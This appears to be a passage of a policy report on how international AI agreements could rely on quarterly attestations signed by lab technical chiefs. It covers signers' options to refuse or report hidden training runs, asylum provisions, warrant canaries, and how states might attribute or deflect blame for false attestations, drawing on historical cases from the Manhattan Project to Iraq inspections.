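Suppose five people sign and each stays in the post for three years on average, so each has about a one-in-twelve chance of leaving in any quarter. At least one will leave in about 35% of ordinary quarters, so normal turnover would easily hide a ministry's replacement of a single reluctant signer. Three or more would leave in the same quarter by chance about 0.5% of the time, or once in 50 years, so the ministry would find it hard to hide the replacement of three or more signers who refused together.

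The ministry could spread the replacements over two years, if the run can wait that long. Fixed functions and exit interviews make each replacement riskier, unless the ministry kept the departing signer ignorant and she has nothing to tell. If the work takes place in a state laboratory with its own staff and chips, the signers needn't change, and inspectors will see the same names every quarter on statements the signers believe. The run would then come to light only through its chips, foreign intelligence or an insider who decides to talk.

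## Whether a signer can refuse and leave

Punishment abroad is so uncertain that the technical chief's decision depends mostly on what would happen to her if she refused. Instead of signing, she could resign, stall, report the run in secret or flee.

Signing is the safest choice this quarter. But the ministry will ask for another form in three months, and each new signature makes a later plea of duress harder to believe.

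Resigning would let the signer avoid the lie without accusing anyone. But she would lose her post, and because she knows about the run, the ministry might have her watched or take her passport. She would risk less by stalling. She could claim to be ill in the last week of the quarter, or ask for a written legal opinion that no official wants to write, though this is unlikely to work more than once or twice.

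A secret report does her no harm while it stays secret. If the ministry traces it to her, it may treat her as a spy and suspect her husband of helping. If she flees, the ministry can't reach her or anyone who travels with her. Her parents and the engineers who worked for her stay behind, and the ministry can question or punish them.

### Two physicists who stopped

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the American atomic bomb project at the end of 1944, after he learned that Germany had given up on building a bomb. Security officers accused him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going. He then resumed his career in Britain.

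Pyotr Kapitsa suffered worse consequences for trying to leave. When he visited home in 1934, the Soviet government refused to let him return to Cambridge, where he had worked for over a decade. In 1945 he asked to leave the Soviet bomb project after quarrelling with Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who ran it. The government took away his institute the next year, and he spent years doing experiments at his country house, but he was never imprisoned for his request.

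Like the German soldiers who refused criminal orders, these men suffered less than one might expect. But neither revealed anything by leaving, and Kapitsa was already famous, which may have protected him. If the technical chief refused to sign, foreign governments would see that her signature was missing from the form, so her government would have more reason to punish her.

### Three who left and talked

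Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, went to France on a business trip in October 1989 and contacted the British embassy in Paris. He told the British that the Soviet biological weapons programme was far larger than Western governments had thought, and spent the rest of his life in England.

By his own account, Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, believed that the Americans had a secret programme too, until he toured their old sites in December 1991 and found none. He resigned soon afterwards and moved to the United States with his wife and children in 1992.

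Both men worked in the programme for years before they left, and both had an unusual chance to get out. Pasechnik's employers sent him abroad, and Alibek left after the Soviet Union collapsed. A signer whose government is stable and keeps her in the country would have neither chance.

Hussein Kamel, the head of Iraq's weapons programmes, drove to Jordan in August 1995 with his brother and their wives, who were Saddam Hussein's daughters. His defection exposed Iraq's biological weapons programme, according to BBC News. But Iraqi exiles didn't want him as a leader, and his hosts grew tired of him. In February 1996 he accepted a promise of pardon and returned to Iraq. Within days, members of his own clan killed him, his brother, his father and other relatives.

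Kamel was powerful and hated, so few signers would face quite the same danger. But a relocation scheme that offers no help after arrival could leave a lonely, unemployed signer vulnerable to a similar promise from her own government.

### Why no Iraqi was interviewed abroad

In November 2002 the UN Security Council tried to make it safer for scientists to talk. Paragraph 5 of its resolution 1441 let inspectors interview Iraqis without government observers, inside or outside the country, and help them and their families travel. The inspectors came from the IAEA, which covered nuclear matters, and UNMOVIC, the UN commission responsible for Iraq's other banned weapons.

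Few Iraqis agreed to speak to inspectors alone, even in Baghdad. UNMOVIC had asked 16 people for private interviews by 28 January 2003 and held none, according to a press statement published by the IAEA (2003). In a speech published by UNMOVIC, its head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council in early March that 10 of the 38 people asked had accepted, seven of them in the previous week. The final count was 14 private interviews out of 54 requested, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*.

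The IAEA separately interviewed 17 people. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, they at first refused to meet without an Iraqi observer, then agreed to come alone if someone taped the conversation, and eventually two accepted a private interview with no tape. Many of the scientists may have wanted a tape so they could later prove they had said nothing disloyal.

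After the invasion, searchers found no active weapons programmes, so many of these people probably had little to reveal. Their reluctance suggests that a private meeting with inspectors can seem dangerous even to someone with no secrets. Iraq relaxed its pressure somewhat. In January it promised to "encourage" people to accept private interviews, and three who had refused then changed their minds, according to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003).

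Interviews abroad were meant to solve this problem, but none took place. The resolution didn't explain how to get families out or who would take them in. Cyprus agreed to host the interviews but refused to grant asylum, although Britain and the United States had offered to take people, as TIME's *UN Moves to Take Iraqi Scientists Abroad* reported. According to the IAEA, its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, wanted assurances that scientists could either get asylum or return safely. *IRAQI SCIENTISTS STAYING PUT* (2003) reported that Iraq effectively ruled the trips out in January.

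Nadis reported in *Spiriting away scientists* that some American officials favoured removing experts by force if they wouldn't leave willingly. Blix, who had his own doubts about interviews abroad, replied that his team would not abduct anyone and was not "serving as a defection agency". By March he was now asking for such interviews, because he found it hard to rule out pressure on people inside Iraq. The IAEA had also just settled its arrangements for them, but the inspectors left on 18 March, before his team or the agency could hold any.

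### The American bill

The US Senate passed a bill by voice vote in late 2002 to give Iraqi weapons scientists a safe haven, just before adjourning for the year, as Fox News' *Bill Gives Iraq Scientists Safe Haven* reported. The House of Representatives didn't act on it. The Senate passed a new version on 20 March 2003, one day after the war began, but it went to a House committee and never became law.

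The U.S. Congress' *Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003* (2003) would have admitted up to 500 scientists, plus relatives. Applicants would have needed "critical and reliable information" about an Iraqi weapons programme and had to be in danger for providing it. They would have had to share it with the US government, but the requirement for UN inspectors was only that they "may be willing" to share it. They would also have given up most of their rights to contest deportation until they became permanent residents.

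So the bill offered help only in exchange for intelligence, and a scientist who had refused to work on weapons but knew nothing important would have got nothing from it. It also came too late for a signer, who has to decide by the end of the quarter and can't rely on a law that a foreign parliament might pass next year.

Congress can move faster for one sympathetic family. In January 1997 Christoph Meili, a night guard at a Swiss bank, saved wartime records from the shredder. He received death threats, and by the end of July Congress had passed a law just for him, his wife and their two children, and they had permanent residence in the United States. But he had already left Switzerland, and his government wasn't trying to keep him there.

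### What happens to people who report

Meili is one of 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker (2026) studied in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* to help design a reporting office for AI. They drew the cases at random from public lists, covering 1978 to 2020.

Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The ranges allow for cases where the facts are unclear. Employers unjustly dismissed 20% to 30%, and 13% to 23% received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of about half but improved those of at least 17%.

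These rates are a poor guide to what the technical chief would face. The sample favours famous cases, and retaliation may have helped make them famous. It also leaves out people who never managed to report anything, perhaps because somebody stopped them. About three-quarters of the cases happened in the United States, where a dismissed employee can at least sue. A government hiding a treaty violation could do much worse to the technical chief than dismiss her.

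At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers in the study made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, so an inspectorate should contact signers early. Only four tried to stay anonymous. Two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, were identified and went to prison.

### A room the ministry can't listen to

Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors secure a building near the lab where AI staff could report in secret. Encrypted messages aren't enough, because a state could put a camera in an employee's home or tamper with her computer. The state would have to send relevant employees to the building regularly, and every visit would last the same time, so a long conversation wouldn't reveal who had made a report.

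This would help the technical chief more than a hotline would, because attending would not be her choice. Iraqi scientists had to accept an invitation that their government knew about, which could make them look suspicious, whereas she would look suspicious if she stayed away.

Inspectors can endanger her by acting on what she tells them. Suppose 60 people visit each month but only eight know where the hidden run is. If inspectors arrive at that site a week after her visit, the ministry has eight suspects. The inspectors could wait, or find a second source such as satellite images before acting, but the run would continue in the meantime.

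The same room could also let a signer refuse without the ministry noticing. If 20 people at the lab were eligible and the inspectorate chose five each quarter, supposedly by lot, anyone could privately ask to be left out. Fifteen names would be missing every time, so the ministry would learn little from any one absence. The drawback is that a larger pool would include some signers who know less than the person who approves the computing budget.

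Baker and colleagues mention asylum as a further incentive, but they doubt that any of these measures would overcome a major state effort to use loyal staff and tell each of them as little as possible.

### What the MIRI draft promises

The MIRI draft agreement from If Anyone Builds It has the most generous terms. Its *Article X* requires members to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, give them safe-conduct travel documents and coordinate their transit. The article covers people who report hidden training or false declarations, and close associates whom the report puts at risk. It forbids retaliation, including imprisonment and restrictions on movement, and makes mistreatment of a whistleblower a separate violation.

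The travel documents are valuable because a government can cancel a signer's passport. The ban on retaliation is less valuable because a state that has already secretly broken the agreement may be willing to break it again.

A report could also reach the government that ordered the violation. Under Article X, the agreement's Executive Council considers the evidence and must approve a surprise inspection by majority vote. Scher and colleagues propose that the council begin with two members, the United States and China. If either had ordered the hidden run, it could block the inspection by voting no, and its representative might learn enough from the evidence to guess who had supplied it. The draft requires members to protect a whistleblower's identity, but that would do little to reassure her if one of those members were the government she feared. The inspectorate's staff should be able to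 order an inspection themselves when a council member is the suspect.

### The signer who refuses and says nothing

A technical chief who won't sign but also won't betray her country's secrets would probably not qualify under Article X, which protects people who provide "credible information" about a violation. A blank form might make inspectors suspicious, but it contains no information about where the run is or who ordered it.

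Beri and Baker suggest giving foreign whistleblowers S visas, which the United States grants to informants. Current law limits these visas to 250 informants a year and requires their information to concern a criminal organisation or terrorism. Even a signer who told everything would not qualify unless Congress amended the law or a court treated a foreign ministry as a criminal organisation.

Ordinary refugee law is more promising. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people outside their country who have a well-founded fear of persecution for reasons that include political opinion, and it doesn't require them to offer the host country anything. A US appeals court held in *Grava v. INS* (2000) that retaliation against someone who exposes official corruption can count as political persecution. The technical chief would have exposed nothing, but her lawyers could argue that the ministry saw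 her refusal as opposition to the government.

A signer would still have to get out of the country, and taking refuge in an embassy or consulate is a poor substitute for leaving. In February 2012 Wang Lijun, a Chinese police chief who had fallen out with his political boss, went to the American consulate in Chengdu. He left after about a day, Chinese officials took him away, and a court later sentenced him to 15 years in prison for several offences, including defection.

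A signer who lied in earlier quarters might also be denied refugee status. The Refugee Convention excludes people who have committed a "serious non-political crime" before reaching the country of refuge. If an AI agreement punished false attestation with ten years in prison, a government could argue that her earlier signatures disqualified her. The agreement should state that earlier false attestations don't disqualify a signer from refugee status.

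The offer should also protect any signer who refuses and fears punishment, whether or not she talks to inspectors. Some people might abuse it to get a visa, but few would be eligible. A dozen labs with five signers each would have 60 signers, plus their families, far fewer than the 500 scientists in the Iraqi bill. Inspectors could still ask a signer what she knows once she and her children are safe.

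### Signers who may not travel

Some AI staff already have trouble leaving their country. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Soon after, *The Information* reported that some employees of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had handed in their passports. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that China had barred two founders of Manus, a Singapore-based AI company, from leaving the country while officials reviewed the company's sale to Meta. These reports relied on unnamed sources, and the *Journal* described advice, not a formal ban.

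Other countries also restrict travel, usually after a secret is out. The United States cancelled Edward Snowden's passport in June 2013, after he leaked documents about its surveillance programmes, and he spent more than a month in a Moscow airport before Russia gave him asylum. Mordechai Vanunu, who revealed Israel's nuclear weapons work to a British newspaper, served 18 years in prison. Israel refused to let him leave the country after his release in 2004.

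If the technical chief can't travel, she can't defect during a trip abroad as Pasechnik did. A foreign travel ban also loses most of its deterrent effect, because her own government already keeps her from the conferences and visits she would lose.

The threat of arrest abroad may encourage such restrictions. According to the *Journal*, Chinese officials worried that the United States might have an executive detained abroad, as had happened to Meng Wanzhou of Huawei. A government that wants to keep its signers at home can therefore say it is protecting them from arrest, and that would be more believable if the agreement promised to arrest dishonest signers.

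Requiring the signer to attest in Vienna every quarter would force the state to let her leave the country each time. The state would probably send someone with her and keep her children at home. The agreement could give her the right to bring her family, but if the state said a child had to stay behind for an exam, inspectors could not easily check whether that was true.

### When rescue looks like recruitment

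A government may see any offer to relocate its scientists as an attempt to recruit spies, sometimes correctly. *U.S. Wants Iraqi Scientists Questioned*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the CIA had debriefed most earlier Iraqi defectors. So the Bush administration wanted the UN to assemble arms specialists from around the world for the interviews, so that the CIA wouldn't seem to be running them. One US official said that scientists would want to be able to say they "didn't betray their country". Yet Agres reported in *US hopes to lure Iraqi scientists* that Joseph Biden, the bill's sponsor, praised people with "the courage to betray" Saddam's weapons programmes.

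The suspicion would be stronger for AI, because the technical chief knows things that a rival lab would pay a great deal for. If she moved to the United States or China, that country could learn how her lab trains its models as well as whether it had cheated. Even a government that complies with the agreement has good reason to dislike it if it helps the country's best engineers leave for a competitor.

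The suspicion also falls on signers who do not intend to leave. A ministry that knows every signer has a standing offer of asylum may watch them all, hold their passports, or choose only signers with elderly parents at home. The best argument against relocation offers is that they could make honest signers less safe.

Much of the problem comes from who offers resettlement. The inspectorate should make the offer, on identical terms to signers in every member state, and resettle people in countries without a leading AI lab. Baker and colleagues would let staff answer only an agreed set of questions and forbid them to hand over models, data or code outside a secure system. The same limits should apply after a signer leaves, and her host country should promise not to let its intelligence services question her. A suspicious ministry might not believe the promise, but these terms would make it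 harder to call her a traitor.

Compulsory private visits should come first because they are less provocative than asylum and would help the many signers who won't leave. Asylum is still necessary for the few who have no other choice, and an inspectorate could tell signers about it in the secured room instead of advertising it.

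## What a missing or false attestation tells other states

Few signers can leave safely, so most who are ordered to lie will probably sign. Other governments could still learn something from a missing attestation or from one that later proves false, so attestations might be worth collecting anyway, as the third view described earlier holds.

### How a warrant canary works

The idea of learning from a missing statement comes mainly from American internet companies. The FBI can demand customer records from a company with a national security letter, which usually forbids the company to disclose the letter. Some companies therefore publish warrant canaries, which are regular statements that they have received no such letter, and stop publishing them once one arrives. The storage firm rsync.net was the first business to do this, in 2006, and it included a recent news headline to prove that each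 statement was new.

A canary relies on a legal difference between forbidding people to speak and compelling them to lie. The US Supreme Court held in 1943 that public schools couldn't make children salute the flag, and in 1977 that New Hampshire couldn't make drivers display its motto on their number plates. Defenders of canaries argue that the government therefore can't compel a false statement either. Courts have hardly tested this argument. Moxie Marlinspike, an American security researcher, wrote in 2014 that every lawyer he had spoken to thought removing a canary would probably have the same legal consequences as announcing the order.

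### What happened when canaries disappeared

Apple said in November 2013 that it had never received an order under section 215 of the Patriot Act, which allowed secret demands for business records. In September 2014, a journalist noticed that the sentence was missing from Apple's next two reports. Others soon suggested that new reporting rules, rather than a secret order, explained the omission. The US Justice Department had changed how companies could report such orders, and Apple had probably reworded its reports to fit.

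Reddit's case was more suggestive. The company dropped its warrant canary from the report it published in March 2016, and its chief executive told users he had been advised not to say anything one way or the other. Many readers took that as confirmation that Reddit had received a secret request for user data, though a cautious lawyer might give the same advice to a company that had received none.

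Riseup, a collective that runs email accounts for activists, failed to renew its canary in late 2016. The lapse correctly signaled a secret legal demand, but readers couldn't be sure until the following February, when Riseup explained that it had received two sealed FBI warrants and a gag order.

The closest match to an attestation with several signers was the canary of SpiderOak, another storage firm. Three people in different places had to sign it every six months. The canary disappeared in August 2018, and the company said it had only changed the format. Schneier (2018), in *SpiderOak's Warrant Canary Died*, thought the company had either received a secret order or misunderstood how canaries work, but concluded that "No one knows" which.

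EFF, an American digital-rights group, helped run Canary Watch, a project that tracked these statements. It began with 11 canaries and had almost 70 when it stopped in May 2016. There were many false alarms because companies often updated their canaries late or changed the wording slightly, and some canaries vanished and came back unchanged. EFF called the project a success because it had made canaries better known, but described the information canaries give as "interesting, but not definitive".

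An AI agreement could avoid much of this confusion by requiring every lab to submit an attestation with the same wording by the same deadline, whereas canaries are voluntary and almost every company writes its own. An inspector could also call a lab the day its form was late.

### Whether an ordering state would respect the difference

Even a democracy can outlaw warrant canaries. Under a 2015 Australian law, investigators need a special warrant to search a journalist's phone and internet records for a source. The law makes it a crime to disclose that such a warrant exists or that one doesn't. An Australian newspaper therefore can't publish a canary about these warrants, so it can't signal that it has received one by taking the canary down.

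An AI agreement would prevent a state from openly using the Australian method, because its labs would have to file attestations. But the ministry in the example has already gone further than Australia did. It needs a false attestation, which is more than the silence the FBI needs from a company.

The technical chief could rely on the difference between silence and lying only if a court were willing to rule against the ministry on a secret project. She might find such a court in the United States. Even if she eventually lost, a sealed case could run past the filing deadline, and the missing form would alert the inspectorate. She would not have this option in a country without independent courts. A missing form is therefore most informative about countries where a signer can safely resist, which are probably not the countries that worry other governments most.

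### How much a lapse should raise suspicion

Suppose other governments think there is a 5% chance that a ministry has ordered the signers at a certain lab to lie. They also think a signer under such an order would fail to sign 30% of the time, while an ordinary signer would fail to sign 2% of the time because of illness or a mix-up over dates. These figures are invented.

The chance that a lab is under orders and its form is missing is 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5%. The chance that it isn't under orders and its form is missing is 0.95 × 0.02, or 1.9%. If a form is missing, the chance that the lab is under orders is therefore 1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 1.9), or 44%. A signed form lowers the chance only from 5% to 3.6%, because most labs under orders submit one too.

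The lapse becomes much less informative if the state can force nearly everyone to sign.

| Situation | Lapses under orders | Other lapses | Chance of an order after a lapse | Chance of an order after a signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some signers resist | 30% | 2% | 44% | 3.6% |
| The state forces most signatures | 3% | 2% | 7% | 5.0% |
| The same, with fewer innocent lapses | 3% | 0.2% | 44% | 4.9% |

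The last row is encouraging. A lapse is informative when signers under orders lapse much more often than other signers do. Drafters can do little about a ministry's pressure on its signers, but they can reduce innocent lapses with reminders, deputies who may sign during an illness, and a few days' grace. If a dozen labs file every quarter, cutting the rate from 2% to 0.2% would reduce innocent lapses from about one a year to about one a decade, and inspectors could investigate each one thoroughly.

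A ministry could respond by making innocent lapses more common. If it had its labs miss 20% of their deadlines when they had nothing to hide, the chance that a lapse reflected an order would again be only 7%, even if 30% of signers under orders refused. The remedy is to make every lapse burdensome for the state. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence first with a request for clarification, then with a focused investigation of the people and sites concerned. After that, inspectors could use more intrusive methods or demand that the state switch off some of its computing clusters. They point out that the burden of a focused investigation gives a state reason to be careful with its paperwork.

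A 7% chance would justify a phone call and an interview with the missing signer. A 44% chance would justify a focused investigation, but not sanctions, since the lab would still be more likely innocent than not.

A long series of signatures may be less reassuring than it looks. If a signer under orders decided afresh each quarter whether to sign, with a 30% chance of refusing, four signatures in a row would lower the chance that she was under orders from 5% to about 1.4%. But her decisions probably aren't independent, so the later signatures add little evidence, and a signature from someone kept unaware of the violation adds none.

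### Iraq's declaration of December 2002

Governments have to establish that a statement is false before they can use it against a state. In 2002 the United States decided too quickly that Iraq's statement was false.

Security Council resolution 1441, adopted that November, gave Iraq 30 days to declare all its weapons programmes. Under paragraph 4, false statements or omissions in Iraq's declarations "and" a failure to comply and cooperate fully would be a further material breach. On a natural reading, the "and" means that a false declaration alone was not enough. A material breach is a violation serious enough to release other parties from their obligations under an agreement, in this case the ceasefire that ended the 1991 Gulf War.

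People overlooked the second condition almost immediately. The summary at the top of the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in ‘Material Breach’ of Disarmament Obligations* (2002) omitted it, although the full text below included it. In December the British ambassador accused Iraq of failing to comply with paragraph 4, and PBS (2002) quoted the paragraph with an ellipsis in place of the second condition.

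The Council's members also disagreed about who would judge Iraq. China and Russia said that only the two inspection bodies could report violations. The United States said that nothing in the resolution stopped a country from defending itself.

Iraq delivered its declaration of about 12,000 pages on 7 December and maintained that it had no banned weapons. On 19 December, Hans Blix gave the Council his first assessment, which the Acronym Institute's *Provisional Assessments of Iraq Weapons Declaration, December 19* (2002) reproduces. He said his inspectors could neither confirm nor disprove Iraq's claim. Most questions remained open because Iraq hadn't supplied supporting evidence. The inspectors had information that seemed to contradict Iraq's account in only a few cases, including one about anthrax.

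The same day, US Secretary of State Colin Powell said the gaps were "not the result of accidents or editing oversights" and amounted to another material breach, Dawn reported. American officials did not yet treat the declaration as a trigger for war, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002). In a later draft resolution, published by CBS News, the United States and Britain accused Iraq of both false statements and a failure to cooperate, but its sponsors never put it to a vote. The invasion began in March 2003. Helfont (2023) writes in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* that it soon became evident that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction.

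The State Department's *Illustrative Examples of Omissions From the Iraqi Declaration* (2002) mistakenly treated Iraq's missing paperwork for an ingredient as evidence of an undeclared weapon. Earlier inspectors had found that Iraq couldn't verifiably account for 2,160 kilograms of growth media, the nutrients used to grow bacteria. The department calculated that this was enough for 26,000 litres of anthrax, then asked why the declaration ignored "these dangerous agents".

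The suspicion had some basis, because Iraq had submitted several inaccurate declarations in the 1990s. But a government that has destroyed its weapons without keeping good records will leave gaps too. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) argues that Iraq's leaders struggled to decide how much to reveal, since neither admissions nor denials seemed likely to end the sanctions, and that problems between the leaders and their subordinates made this harder. Suppose a guilty state would leave such gaps 90% of the time and an innocent one with poor records 80% of the time (invented figures again). An observer who thought guilt 50% likely before seeing the gaps should then think it only 53% likely.

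A personal attestation is less open to this kind of misreading because it makes a narrower claim. Iraq had to account for everything it had ever made, whereas the technical chief's form covers one lab's large runs over three months. An agreement should treat missing records as a reason for questions, and treat an attestation as false only when the inspectorate has found a run that contradicts it. Only the inspectorate should make that finding, so that a rival government can't declare an attestation false on its own.

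### Whose lie it is

If inspectors find the hidden run, the false attestation makes it harder for the lab to claim it misunderstood the rules. Scher makes a similar point about requiring labs to register research plans in advance. If a forbidden project goes ahead under that rule, either the reviewers misjudged it or somebody deliberately avoided the review. If the technical chief has also certified four times that there were no unregistered runs, she would struggle to claim that she forgot one.

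A false attestation is good evidence of what the executive who signed it knew, but she would sign the same false form whether she was acting on her own or following the ministry's orders. Other governments need separate evidence to show that the ministry directed the violation.

The International Law Commission's *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) set out when a state must answer for someone's conduct. They aren't a treaty, but international courts often rely on them. Four of the articles matter most here.

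| Article | Whose conduct counts as the state's | In the technical chief's case |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Organs of the state, such as ministries and the armed forces | The ministry's order to sign, and anything a state laboratory does |
| 5 | People or bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, when they act in that role | The false form, if a statute appoints her to attest for the country |
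| 8 | People who act on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | The run and the form, if others can prove the order |
| 11 | Anyone whose conduct the state later acknowledges and adopts as its own | The run, if the government defends it and keeps the model |

Article 8 requires more than general support. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but held that it would be responsible for their abuses only if it had effective control of the operations in which they took place. By that standard, a government that ordered a hidden run would be responsible for it, though outsiders would have to prove the order. If the government knew nothing about the run, giving the lab cheap electricity and a large grant would not make it responsible.

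Article 5 gives other governments an easier way to attribute a false attestation to the state. If national law appoints the technical chief to attest on the country's behalf, her false form is the state's act even if nobody told her to lie, because a state is responsible for such people even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. But the same appointment would strengthen her claim to functional immunity, so this arrangement makes sense only if the state waives that immunity in advance.

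A simpler rule would treat any false attestation by a lab as a breach by the lab's own state. Governments would object that one dishonest executive could then put an innocent country in breach. The agreement could meet that objection by treating the breach as repaired if the government reported the lie before inspectors found it, stopped the run and gave inspectors access to the people involved.

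Even without such a clause, a government that blamed its lab might still have violated the draft agreement that Scher works from, because overlooking a large hidden run could count as failing in its duty to prevent forbidden research. But this is a lesser charge than ordering the run and lying about it, so a guilty government would gladly accept it instead.

### The price of claiming immunity

A government may have to take a clearer position if another country arrests its signer. The leading case, *Djibouti v. France*, also concerned false statements. French investigators suspected Djibouti's state prosecutor and its head of national security of pressing witnesses to lie about the death of a French magistrate. Djibouti told the ICJ that both men had functional immunity.

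The ICJ rejected the claim in June 2008, partly because Djibouti had never told the French authorities that the men's acts were its own. The ICJ added that when a state asks a foreign court to stop a case because of its officials' immunity, it assumes responsibility for any wrongful act they committed in the matter.

If that is right, the ministry has two options when police arrest the technical chief abroad. It can claim immunity for her and accept that the form was the state's own statement, or it can disown her and give her a strong reason to tell the prosecutors who gave the order. Claiming immunity isn't a confession, because the ministry could still insist that the form was true. But if inspectors later proved that the run took place, the ministry could no longer claim that she had acted without its approval.

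In 2026, the International Law Commission's drafting committee considered a provision based on the ICJ's remark and decided against it, as Fife (2026) reported in *Immunity of State officials from foreign criminal jurisdiction*. Members asked whether the rule would apply only to functional immunity and whether it would confuse a state's responsibility with an individual's guilt. Governments would also have had no opportunity to comment on it. The committee left these issues to the commentary.

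That leaves one paragraph of one judgment, which is weak support for such an important consequence. An AI agreement could state explicitly that a government claiming immunity for a signer accepts the attestation as its own statement. A government could still avoid the choice by staying silent on immunity and privately seeking a prisoner exchange.

### When the state blames the signer

Baker and colleagues propose using reporting duties to tell a rogue firm from a government-backed one. A government should normally notice a large violation on its own territory sooner than foreign inspectors do. If it reports the violation, that suggests that the firm acted alone, whereas a failure to report suggests that the government was involved.

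This is a sensible starting point, and Baker and colleagues offer it only as a possibility. Failure to report may mean that officials were incompetent or that the lab hid its work well. A report is also easy to fake. Once the ministry realises that inspectors are getting close, it can announce that it has uncovered fraud at the lab and arrest the technical chief.

Her attestations would help the ministry do this, because every form has her name on it and none has the minister's. Instead of having to explain its own denials, the government can present her signed false statement and name her as the culprit. Prosecuting her would then look like the enforcement it promised. In this way, personal attestations could make a guilty government's story more believable.

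Something similar happened in Pakistan. In February 2004 Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who had led its uranium enrichment programme, confessed on television to passing on nuclear technology and said the government had not authorised it. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Khan spent years under house arrest, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him. In 2008 he withdrew the confession and said the army had known about a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea. Outsiders still disagree about how much Pakistan's leaders knew.

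Blaming a subordinate doesn't always work. When the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, NASA announced that a weather research aircraft was missing. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, then revealed that the pilot was alive and in Soviet custody, and the US State Department claimed that Washington had authorised no such flight. Within days President Eisenhower took responsibility. The alternative was to let the world believe that American officers could send spy planes over the Soviet Union without his knowledge.

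A government that blames its technical chief has the same problem, because it admits that it can't control its leading lab. Whether she acted alone or under orders, other governments could reasonably demand much closer inspection. They need to know who gave the order only if they want to punish the state.

For that purpose, other states would have to look beyond the attestation. International law lets them draw inferences when the accused state holds most of the evidence. After mines damaged British warships in Albanian waters in 1946, the ICJ said Albania's control of the area didn't by itself prove it knew about the mines. But Britain could rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because that control made direct proof hard to obtain. The court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge.

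The most useful circumstantial evidence about a hidden run would be what the signer couldn't have arranged herself. She probably can't reserve power from the national grid, put soldiers at the gate or get thousands of chips through customs without leaving a record. Inspectors should therefore find out who owned the sites, who paid for the electricity and who imported the chips.

The government's behaviour after the discovery would matter too. If it had really been deceived, it would have little reason to keep the model. The militants who seized the American embassy in Tehran were not proven to have acted on Iran's orders, but in 1980 the ICJ held Iran responsible for the continued occupation because its leaders had endorsed it and decided to prolong it. Other states could make a similar argument against a government that kept using a model from a supposedly rogue run.

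Inspectors should also insist on questioning the technical chief outside the country before any trial. A government with nothing to hide would lose little by agreeing. A refusal wouldn't prove that the government gave the order, since it might be worried about other secrets she knows. But a refusal should make it harder to believe that the signer acted alone.

The inspectorate could prepare for this by letting every signer leave a sealed statement during the compulsory private visits, to be opened only if her government accused her. A statement made before the run came to light would be more credible than one made from a cell. She might still lie in it to protect herself, so inspectors would need to check it against the sites and records it named. But a ministry considering blaming her could not be sure whether she had left a statement or what it said.
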